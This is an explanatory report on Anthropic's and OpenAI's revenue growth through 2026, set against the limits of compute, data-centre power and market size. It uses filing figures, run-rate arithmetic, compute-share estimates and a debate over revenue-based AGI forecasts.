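# Can AI Revenue and Usage Keep Growing Tenfold a Year? The Limits Set by Chips, Power and Data Centres

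## What has grown tenfold a year, and how it is measured

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude AI models and sells access to them, mainly to businesses. Its revenue rose more than ninefold in 2024, almost twelvefold in 2025, and faster still in the first half of 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has grown more slowly from a larger base. Growth like this could continue, or it could slow to the pace at which companies can add computing capacity, since every answer from an AI model uses some. Customers could also stop increasing their spending before capacity runs short.

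Many AI forecasts depend on how fast revenue grows. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, put the two companies' combined revenue at a little over $100 billion a year. That is just under a thousandth of world output, which was $118 trillion last year according to the World Bank figure in Mint. You and Bye calculated that if AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. At tenfold a year, it would take about three. They say this is not a reasonable forecast, and argue that either growth will slow within that time or AI will change the whole economy. Revenue is also used to forecast when AI will do people's work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research.

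### The revenue record

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders knew Anthropic's revenue only from leaks and the company's announcements. In late October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Financial Express reports $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times the figure for the same months of 2025.

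Quarterly growth is much less steady than annual growth. The 2026 figures in the table below come from Anthropic's filing and from documents seen by Bloomberg and summarised in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*. The 2025 figures come from *Anthropic Aktie*, a German stock-market article that uses data from the financial data firm Fiscal.ai. The last column shows how many times revenue would multiply in a year if it grew at that quarter's rate for four quarters.

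| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue, $ billion | Growth on the previous quarter | Annualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.78 | 107% | 18x |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 77% | 10x |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 49% | 4.9x |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 130% | 28x |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 144% | 35x |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 47% | 4.7x |

"Tenfold a year" is an average over faster and slower quarters. Only one quarter in the table, the third of 2025, grew at a tenfold annual rate. Growth was slow in the third quarter of 2026, which Anthropic attributes partly to price cuts, but it looks almost the same as growth in the last quarter of 2025, which came immediately before the two fastest quarters in the table.

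Forecasters misread the earlier pause. Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to Anthropic's revenue after it reached $1 billion a year, and found growth of 10x a year, with a range of 8x to 12x. It also found weak evidence that growth slowed to 7x a year after July 2025. According to press reports at the time, Anthropic itself was planning for growth of 4x or less in 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, it took in seven times its whole 2025 revenue.

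OpenAI's revenue has grown over a longer period and more slowly. It reportedly earned $28 million in 2022, the year it launched ChatGPT, and was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year during 2023. Its revenue tripled in 2024, and its annual rate more than tripled between August 2025 and August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Epoch AI's fitted trend for OpenAI is 3.4x a year. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to figures from The Information repeated in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* also reported the third-quarter rise. The two rivals therefore grew at about the same speed in that quarter.

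Anthropic started behind OpenAI and overtook it, so some of its growth may have come from taking OpenAI's customers rather than from growth in the market. To remove that effect, You and Bye added the two companies together. Their combined annual revenue rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 7.5x in 2026. Combined revenue has never grown tenfold in a year, but its growth has sped up every year, which is unusual for a business of this size.

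Growth did not accelerate throughout 2026. You and Bye noted that the combined rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The two companies' combined quarterly revenue shows the slowdown more sharply, rising from $10.4 billion to $18.3 billion and then to $27.0 billion. The second quarter's rise annualises to about 9.4x and the third's to about 4.8x.

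### Run-rate revenue

The dollar amounts in the table are recognised revenue, which is what a company books in its accounts for a period that has ended. Most headlines instead use run-rate revenue, which scales a recent slice of sales up to a year. The Information reported that OpenAI multiplies its revenue over four weeks by 13. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews report that Willison (2026) quoted.

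Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in Asianet Newsable's *How High Can ANT Stock Go?* Most of the run-rate is therefore extrapolated from four weeks of usage, and customers need not use as much in the next four. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) cites an extreme case, which an anonymous consultant described to Axios, of a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' use of Claude. He calculates that this month's spending would add $6 billion to an annualised figure.

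A growing company's run-rate at the end of a year is higher than the revenue it booked during that year. If revenue grows tenfold over the year at an even pace and ends at a run-rate of R, the company books R × (1 − 1/10) ÷ ln 10, or 39% of R. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion and booked $4.59 billion, or 51%, because growth came early in the year. Both measures are valid, but comparing one company's run-rate with another's booked revenue can be misleading by a factor of two.

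Anthropic's run-rate was $14 billion in mid-February 2026, $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. Recognised revenue for the second quarter matched these figures well. It comes to $46 billion a year, between the early April run-rate and the $65 billion reported for the end of July. The tech writer Ed Zitron had doubted the $30 billion, and Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, had warned that leaked figures hardly ever match what companies later report under regulatory scrutiny.

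Anthropic's latest run-rate was $81 billion on 31 October, up $10 billion in a month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That 14% monthly rise compounds to about 4.9x over a year, close to the third quarter's pace. Over the previous two months, the run-rate rose from $65 billion in July to $71 billion, an annual pace of only 1.7x. Revenue over 28-day windows is noisy and the July figure came from a leak, so neither growth rate is strong evidence on its own.

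Investors had more trouble estimating OpenAI's run-rate. In late September a source told Reuters that the run-rate was approaching $70 billion and had risen by more than 70% since the start of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. Within about a week the reported figure was $50 billion. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reported that investors had added 70% to their own August estimate of $40 billion. If the 70% was measured from the start of July, the August estimate already included some of that growth, and investors counted it twice. OpenAI's recognised revenue supports this reading. It was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or $27 billion a year, and 70% more than that is $46 billion, close to the $50 billion figure.

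### Two ways to book a cloud sale

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their service through hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When a customer buys Claude this way, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some of its cloud sales, OpenAI books only the share it keeps. Albergotti reported that on one dollar of sales through a cloud partner, OpenAI counts its 20-cent cut and Anthropic counts the whole dollar.

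Accounting rules allow both, depending on whether the seller is the principal in the sale or an agent. The accounting professor Francine McKenna explained in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that the principal controls the client relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic regards itself as the principal. McKenna said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on the case they make to the American securities regulator.

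The choice of accounting method matters a good deal in judging which company is ahead, but hardly affects Anthropic's measured growth rate. In April 2026 a source told Albergotti that booking sales at full price would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's run-rate. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, which Anthropic would make up in 10 to 17 days at tenfold annual growth. The method would change the growth rate only if the share of sales made through cloud providers shifted quickly.

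### The arithmetic of tenfold growth

Growth rates compound, so a yearly multiple is the quarterly multiple raised to the fourth power. Growing tenfold a year means growing 78% a quarter, or 21% a month, and doubling every 3.6 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 10). At the third quarter's pace of 4.7x a year, revenue doubles every 5.4 months.

Raising to the fourth power also magnifies differences between quarters. Growth of 60% a quarter gives 6.6x a year, and growth of 100% gives 16x. This is why the last column of the table ranges from 4.7x to 35x while the quarterly rates differ only by a factor of three, and why a single annualised quarter is a poor forecast.

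Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier gives a steadier growth figure, but one that is slow to show changes. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of the third quarter of 2025, which is the product of the last four steps in the table: 1.49 × 2.30 × 2.44 × 1.47. If growth now stays at 47% a quarter, the year-on-year figure for the fourth quarter of 2026 would still be about 12x, because the new 47% replaces the 49% of a year before. It would then drop to 7.7x in the first quarter of 2027 and 4.6x in the second. Anthropic could therefore report twelvefold growth in early 2027 after six months of growing at less than half that pace.

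### Tokens, users and dollars

Revenue is what customers pay. Usage is usually measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, typically a word or part of one. AI models read and write in tokens, and companies mostly charge by the token.

Google's figures for AI use and revenue measure different things, so none can substitute for another. In October 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was processing 32 billion tokens a minute for customers who connect their own software to its models, 40% more than a few months earlier, as AdExchanger's *Google Earned More Than $100 Billion In Ad Revenue Last Quarter* reported. That is about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month. A year before, Google had announced a monthly total of 1.3 quadrillion, but that covered all of its AI products. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users, and revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing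 power as well as AI models, rose 103% over the year to $30.7 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

They diverge partly because the number of tokens per request varies. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use far more tokens. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cited an analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. Token counts can therefore rise sharply even if people ask the same number of questions. The Decoder concluded that Google's total mostly reflected computing effort and was a poor measure of practical value.

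Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47% without them if customers had bought just as much at the old prices, though they might not have.

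User counts have grown at a different rate from revenue. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, a share that had risen only slightly since the second quarter. OpenAI's revenue rose by half over the same months. Much of the difference probably came from businesses, since the source who spoke to Reuters said that enterprise sales had more than doubled since July. At Anthropic, existing customers account for most of the growth. The company reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which on the usual definition means that last year's customers now spend nine times what they spent then. Total revenue rose about thirteenfold over the same twelve months.

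Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, argues that tokens are a better guide than revenue to who will lead in the long run, because OpenAI charges less per token and is gaining share of them. His investment gives him an obvious interest in saying so. Tokens are still the right measure of how much computing capacity the industry needs. Dollars are a better measure of AI's weight in the economy, though a price cut can hide a rise in use.

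### Compute, gigawatts and the S-curve

Compute here means computing capacity for AI, measured as the number of working AI chips weighted by their peak calculating speed. The common unit is the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with three times the H100's peak speed counts as three H100-equivalents. This measure leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may do quite different amounts of work.

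Data centre capacity is measured in gigawatts of electrical power. One gigawatt is a billion watts. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts alone, and more with its share of servers and cooling, so a gigawatt can run well under 1.4 million of them. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so a gigawatt of capacity built in 2026 provides more compute than one built in 2023.

AI companies divide their compute between developing models, through training and research, and serving them, which means running finished models to answer customers. Only serving brings in revenue directly. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That spending rose less than fourfold while revenue rose fourteenfold. Anthropic and OpenAI have also been able to expand their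 compute faster than the world as a whole because, as Epoch AI points out, others hold most of the world's AI compute.

Growth in new products and technologies usually follows an S-curve. It starts slowly, speeds up, and levels off as the market fills or it reaches some limit. You and Bye suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of such curves, one for each jump in what the models can do. ChatGPT started one curve. Coding agents, programs that write and test software on a user's instructions, started another when they became good enough for everyday use around the end of 2025.

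The simplest mathematical model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A company that starts out growing tenfold a year and has reached a share s of its ceiling grows by a factor of 10 to the power (1 − s) a year. At a tenth of the ceiling, it still grows 7.9x a year, which is hard to distinguish from tenfold growth in noisy data. At half the ceiling, it grows 3.2x a year.

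The formula can also be used to estimate a revenue ceiling from a growth rate, but Anthropic's record shows that the estimate can be too low. Its growth in the last quarter of 2025, 4.9x annualised, would have put the company 31% of the way to a ceiling of about $27 billion a year. By early April 2026 its run-rate had passed $30 billion. The same calculation for the third quarter of 2026 gives a ceiling of a little over $200 billion, which is no more reliable.

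## The case that tenfold growth can continue

In early 2026 Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, used Anthropic's revenue to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. By AGI he meant AI so useful that AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the people. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, reaching about $10 billion a year at the end of 2025, and he supposed that it might keep growing at that rate. He guessed that the leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when developers build AGI. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028, so AGI would arrive between those dates.

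Larsen set the bottom of the range at $100 billion because a lower figure would have meant AGI within 2026, which he thought unlikely. He set the top at $10 trillion because a company earning more than that would be taking about a tenth of world output, and the whole AI industry would then probably account for half or more, which he found hard to picture without AGI. He trusted this range more than almost any other way of dating AGI, because revenue tracks what AI does in the world, while nobody knows which benchmark score or amount of training compute corresponds to AGI. He was less sure of the growth rate. He thought growth would probably slow but could not say when, and he could also imagine it lasting until AGI.

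The argument is most sensitive to the growth rate. At tenfold growth, doubling the upper figure to $20 trillion delays the last date by less than four months, whereas slower growth delays it by years. From October's run-rate of $81 billion, $10 trillion is about two years away at tenfold growth, three years at the third quarter's 4.7x, and more than four years at 3x.

Anthropic's run-rate has already grown nearly tenfold in 2026. It began the year at about $9 billion, so it has to reach $90 billion by the end of December, 11% above the October figure. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, Anthropic will recognise $50 billion for the year, eleven times its 2025 revenue.

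Forecasters who used other methods have put similar milestones later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, moved his median date for an "automated coder", a milestone that covers only programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, uses a model based on compute growth and algorithmic progress, with deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, though that is a much higher bar than Larsen's.

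### New capabilities and new markets

Larsen's extrapolation doesn't explain why growth would continue. You and Bye describe growth as a stack of S-curves, which can continue as long as new capabilities keep opening new markets. OpenAI's growth fell to 3x the year after ChatGPT's first burst, and You and Bye think the burst from coding agents could also fade quickly unless models pass another threshold. They suggest two possible thresholds, agents that can carry out large projects and agents that can do office work outside programming, but they do not know how many remain.

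Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same pattern to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that the chatbot was already reaching a point where a smarter model did little for the average consumer, but that this was a limit of the chatbot as a product. He said better models kept enabling uses that had been impossible three months earlier.

Successive S-curves add up to steady tenfold annual growth only if each new market is much larger than the last. If a new curve starts every T years, each must level off 10^T times higher than the one before, so markets that open a year apart must each be ten times larger than the last. ChatGPT and useful coding agents arrived about three years apart, and at that spacing each market would have to be a thousand times larger.

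There may not be room for many such steps. Anthropic's prospectus values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Cabot Wealth, an investment publisher. That is about 500 times Anthropic's October run-rate, so even if one company collected all of it, tenfold growth could last less than three more years. Cabot Wealth also found the results in the prospectus's customer case studies impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences but poor elsewhere. Companies pick their best examples for a prospectus, so the poor results are a fairly bad sign for the next curve.

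Revenue also grows when more customers adopt existing products, which economists call diffusion. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and startups take up a new tool many months before large companies, which have to put it through legal review and security checks and then roll it out to thousands of staff. Adoption is still spreading among Anthropic's customers. The number bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from about 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026, Khaleej Times reported.

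You and Bye argue that how long growth lasts depends partly on how much of it comes from better models and how much from diffusion, because diffusion slows sharply after a few years. They expect revenue would still rise for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. For tenfold growth to continue, each new level of capability would need to start its own diffusion curve.

Anthropic has some evidence that this happens. The company says that each new version of Claude has boosted sales, and more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The 80% figure doesn't by itself show that new models increase revenue, because customers could have switched from an old model to its replacement without spending more.

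The slowdown in 2026 looks like one growth curve flattening before the next has started. Anthropic's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026), and the AI companies were still looking for a market bigger than coding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz instead thought that Anthropic's models had gone through a rough patch compared with OpenAI's, and he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Growth was much faster in October than in September, but it only matched the third quarter's pace.

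### From revenue to compute to better models

Growth in AI revenue can also feed itself. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Amodei told Patel that a lab has to use compute both for training and for serving customers. A lab that only trained models would have no revenue, so it could not raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. One that only served customers would fall behind its rivals and lose those customers.

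Amodei's round numbers allow an estimate of how strong the loop is. Suppose a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving, and the $50 billion of serving supports $150 billion of revenue. If the company spent all of that revenue on compute the next year, its compute budget would be 1.5 times as large. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about 1.8 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. At that ratio, the loop would not quite double Anthropic's compute budget each year, even with nothing set aside for salaries. A dollar buys more computing each year, which helps, but Amodei says data centres take a year or two to build, and that slows the loop.

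Tenfold growth therefore needs money from outside this simple loop, more revenue from each dollar of compute, or both. Investors provide money today for revenue they expect later. In November 2026 Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised $107.3 billion in the share offering and a private sale alongside it, about three times the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Anthropic also increased its revenue per dollar of compute between early 2025 and early 2026.

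AI could also speed up its own development, so that the same compute produces better models sooner. Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the effect to keep growing. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If coding were half of AI research and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast.

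Patel doubted that coding models helped this much, because the company with the best one had not pulled steadily ahead and the leading labs kept swapping places. Amodei replied that the advantage had been too small to notice until recently but was now starting to add up, and that Anthropic could not fully stop rivals from using its models.

Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet in September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow together. If the industry did, new markets would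 open later, and revenue would depend more on diffusion.

### What Amodei planned for

Amodei told Patel that tenfold growth obviously could not go on forever, since "the GDP is only so large", and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026. He had to decide in advance how much compute to buy. If he assumed tenfold growth, he would expect $1 trillion a year of revenue by the end of 2027 and commit to a matching amount of compute. If revenue then came in at $800 billion, or grew 5x a year instead of 10x, Anthropic would go bankrupt. So he bought enough for what he called "pretty strong upside worlds" but not enough for tenfold growth.

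Growth then sped up. At Anthropic's 2026 developer conference, Amodei said that the company had planned for anything from slight growth to 10x and had seen 80x, annualised, in the first quarter, according to CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. He blamed this for the company's shortage of compute. The 80x figure implies that revenue tripled from the start to the end of the quarter. It is higher than the 28x for recognised revenue, which averages over the whole quarter. Amodei said elsewhere that 80x would not continue and that Anthropic was planning for compute to grow 10x a year, according to an interview summary by CEOInterviews. The slowdown he had predicted came in the third quarter, and the prospectus warns investors that the growth rate could decline, as Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) reported.

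Even so, he expected growth to stay very fast. He thought powerful AI might be a good enough product for revenue to grow 3x to 5x a year, or even 10x, from a base of hundreds of billions of dollars, and he found it hard to see a world without trillions in AI revenue before 2030. He thought the size of the economy would eventually limit this growth. He put growth in compute at about 3x a year and thought AI might raise economic growth to 10% or 20% a year, so compute growth would have to slow once compute became a large share of economic output.

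### Objections to Larsen's argument

One critic called Larsen's argument circular. Anthropic could earn $10 trillion a year only by building AGI, the critic argued, so a forecast of that revenue already assumes AGI and cannot be a reason to expect it. The critic compared this to seeing a puppy double in size in a few weeks, projecting that it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and concluding that it must be a mutant because only a mutant could grow that large. Another version of the objection extrapolated Uber's revenue until half the world's population had to drive for the company.

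A defender of Larsen answered that every puppy so far has stopped growing, whereas AI has an obvious way to expand into most of the economy, because people do all of the economy's work and AI could in principle do what people do. The critic agreed, and said the complaint was only about the form of the inference. The jokes about the puppy and Uber only restate the charge of circularity and give no evidence about when AI revenue will slow.

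The charge of circularity is partly right, because a forecast of $10 trillion in revenue and a forecast of AGI will be right or wrong together, so the first is not independent evidence for the second. But revenue that has already arrived can be evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI by the end of 2028 a 5% chance, and thinks revenue has a 50% chance of growing tenfold in 2027 if AGI is that close and a 5% chance otherwise. If revenue does grow tenfold in 2027, Bayes' rule implies that the sceptic should raise the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 from 5% to about 34%. These numbers are made up, but they show how each year's revenue can count as evidence without circularity.

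Yarrow Bouchard made a broader objection in May 2026, in reply to the essay *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*. Bouchard argued that a trend means little without an explanation of its cause, and that the revenue so far is compatible with an investment bubble, or with AI that is useful in narrow ways but does not come close to leading to AGI. A sceptic in the same discussion extrapolated the revenue of Jersey Mike's, an American sandwich chain growing about 15% a year, and calculated that it would overtake the American economy within about thirty years. It would actually take about sixty, which weakens the comparison, because extending a three-year trend by sixty years is much more reckless than extending it by two.

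Bouchard is right that Larsen gave no cause for the growth in the argument itself. New markets and the loop from revenue to compute are possible causes, so the case survives the objection, but it now depends on them. Anyone who expects tenfold growth in 2027 has to say which new market will supply it, and so far growth from office work outside coding is more hoped for than demonstrated. The bubble explanation seems weaker to me than the narrow-AI one.

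Hype can inflate a share price for years, but it is a less convincing explanation when businesses keep paying more for a product they use every day.

One sceptic offered to bet that Anthropic's run-rate would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027, a level it would have passed by then on the trend of the previous three years. If October's pace lasts, the run-rate would be about $204 billion on that date, so the bet is close to even.

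Other critics objected to the dollar range. One said $100 billion was far too low, since Walmart's annual revenue is about $700 billion and nobody thinks it is close to AGI. A defender replied that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, while AI companies sell something new. A more damaging objection is that AI only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after spreading through the economy for another decade. One of Larsen's defenders accepted this and suggested limiting the argument to the next two years or so, since a company that reached $10 trillion by 2029 would have had no time to build products around a merely good model. If growth slows, the projected date of AGI moves later, and high revenue also becomes a worse sign of AGI.

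The strongest objection to the tenfold rate itself is that Anthropic was overtaking a rival. Its revenue run-rate rose about 650-fold between the start of 2024 and July 2026, from $100 million to $65 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI together grew 50-fold over roughly the same period. The remaining factor of 13, or 40% of Anthropic's growth on a logarithmic scale, came from its share of the pair's revenue rising from about 5% to 62%. Some of that gain may be revenue from coding agents that OpenAI never had, rather than from customers it lost. But a 62% share can grow only another 1.6-fold before it reaches 100%, and after that Anthropic can grow no faster than the two companies combined.

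At the pair's third-quarter pace of 4.8x a year, Larsen's window closes around the end of 2029 instead of 2028, so the objection delays his date by about a year. The delay would be longer if growth slowed further. Several of his critics expected it to, because Anthropic's compute only about triples each year, and for revenue to grow faster than that, customers would have to pay ever more for each unit of compute.

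## The case that growth will fall to the pace of computing supply

If revenue grows tenfold in a year while compute triples, each unit of compute has to earn 3.3 times as much as it did the year before. A commenter called Daniel, apparently Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, made this argument in reply to Larsen in early 2026. He expected Anthropic's compute to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028, so the company would need that 3.3-fold increase each year. After three such years, a unit of compute would have to earn 37 times as much as at the start. He thought Anthropic had grown until then largely by using more of its compute to serve customers, and would now have to charge them more for each calculation.

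Anthropic's run-rate then tripled in one quarter. Another commenter pointed out that Daniel had made such a jump look unlikely, and Daniel replied that he was surprised but stood by his argument. His arithmetic is true by definition, but he underestimated how fast revenue per unit of compute can rise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic was running in 2026 on capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Its compute can therefore hardly have tripled between January and March, and most of the jump must have come from earning more on the compute it already had.

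### Four factors, two with a ceiling

A lab's revenue is the product of four quantities:

revenue = world compute × the lab's share of world compute × the share of the lab's compute used for serving × revenue per unit of serving compute

If world compute triples in a year and a lab's share of it rises by a third, the lab has four times as much compute. To grow revenue tenfold, it needs a further 2.5x from using more of its compute for serving or earning more on each unit.

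Neither Anthropic's share of world compute nor the share of its own compute that serves customers can exceed 100%. At the end of 2025 it had at least 1 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, or about 6%, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, as Tom's Hardware calculated from the prospectus. If Anthropic rented every AI chip in the world and gave up training and research, its serving compute would grow about 60-fold, enough for less than two years of tenfold growth.

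World compute and revenue per unit of serving compute have no fixed ceiling. World compute grows as fast as companies can make, power and pay for chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Revenue per unit depends on what customers will pay and on what rivals charge for a similar model.

Daniel's account of Anthropic's growth doesn't fit the latest years, though it may fit earlier ones. The serving share fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later. Over the same period, spending on serving rose only 2.3-fold while revenue rose 14-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in about six times as much. Anthropic could raise its revenue about 1.6-fold by returning to a 44% serving share, if customers wanted the extra capacity, but it could do that only once.

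Labs would rather not shift more of their compute from training to serving. Patel argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that a lab spending most of its compute on serving would in effect be declaring that AI progress had stalled, because better models were no longer worth the cost of training. He thinks serving has nonetheless risen from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to around half.

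If the serving share stays where it is, a lab can grow revenue tenfold on three times the compute only by raising its profit margin or by passing a higher price of compute on to customers. Margins soon approach their 100% limit. A lab that spends 20 cents on serving compute for every dollar of sales has a margin of 80%. After a year in which compute triples and revenue grows tenfold, it spends 6 cents per dollar, a margin of 94%. After a second such year it spends 1.8 cents, a margin of 98%. Patel points out that a lab's margin depends on how much better its model is than the next best one, and he finds margins in the mid-90s by the end of 2027 hard to believe.

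He concludes that if tenfold growth continues, compute will have to become several times more expensive, because smarter models will generate more revenue from the same chips. He doesn't predict that the trend will continue and sees no deep reason why it must. He admits that forecasts of scarcity have a poor record, since high prices usually push people to find substitutes or produce more, but he thinks compute is different because chipmakers can't expand quickly.

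### How much of the world's compute is left to take

While a lab's share of world compute is small, it can outgrow the world's supply by taking a larger share. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how long Anthropic and OpenAI could keep doing this. It started from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Buyers need time to install chips, so about 16 million were operating if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, which Epoch AI estimated from the power capacity of the data centres the company rents. Anthropic had a million or more, which gave the two labs 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute.

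Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute. They use much of it for purposes other than frontier models, such as recommending posts and adverts, and Google rents a large part to outside customers. Epoch AI thinks even the five best-equipped labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) had less than half of the world total between them.

OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's grew threefold in 2025. At those rates, the two companies' share grows by a third each year (4 ÷ 3). Starting from 20%, it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Because they would then hold most of the world's compute, theirs could grow only about as fast as the total.

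This timetable is very sensitive to how fast the labs' compute grows. At fourfold growth a year, Anthropic and OpenAI would go from 20% to 100% of world compute in about five and a half years. If they needed tenfold growth in compute to get tenfold growth in revenue, they would reach 100% in 16 months, by the spring of 2027. No lab plans to expand compute nearly that fast, so tenfold revenue growth has to come mostly from earning more on each unit of compute.

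Epoch AI calls the projection naive and its own estimates of the labs' compute tentative. The labs may also find the remaining compute hard to get, because other customers have reserved much of it under long contracts. If Google, Meta and xAI also increase their shares, the remaining compute will run out sooner.

Once the labs could no longer expand faster than the world's supply of compute, their growth would slow but not stop. Epoch AI points out that world compute would keep growing for years even if capital spending stayed flat, and that labs can keep training new models with a fixed amount of compute. But to keep the labs' compute growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

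### The labs' capacity in gigawatts

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't publish its data-centre capacity. Its prospectus gives no gigawatt figures, according to Tom's Hardware, so every number for Anthropic in the table below comes from a rival, a newsletter or unnamed people.

OpenAI's figures up to 2025 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Its plans and its estimates of Anthropic's capacity come from a memo it sent to investors in April 2026, which Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* and Quartz (2026) reported. The fourth column comes from two people with knowledge of Anthropic's plans, who spoke to The Indian Express in November for *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. The projection in the last column was made by Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, and reported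 in Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*.

| Year | OpenAI, GW | Anthropic: OpenAI's estimate, GW | Anthropic: people with knowledge of its plans, GW | Anthropic: Measured AI's projection, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 | | | |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.4 | | 1.4 |
| 2026 | | 3 to 4 | over 3.5 | 5 |
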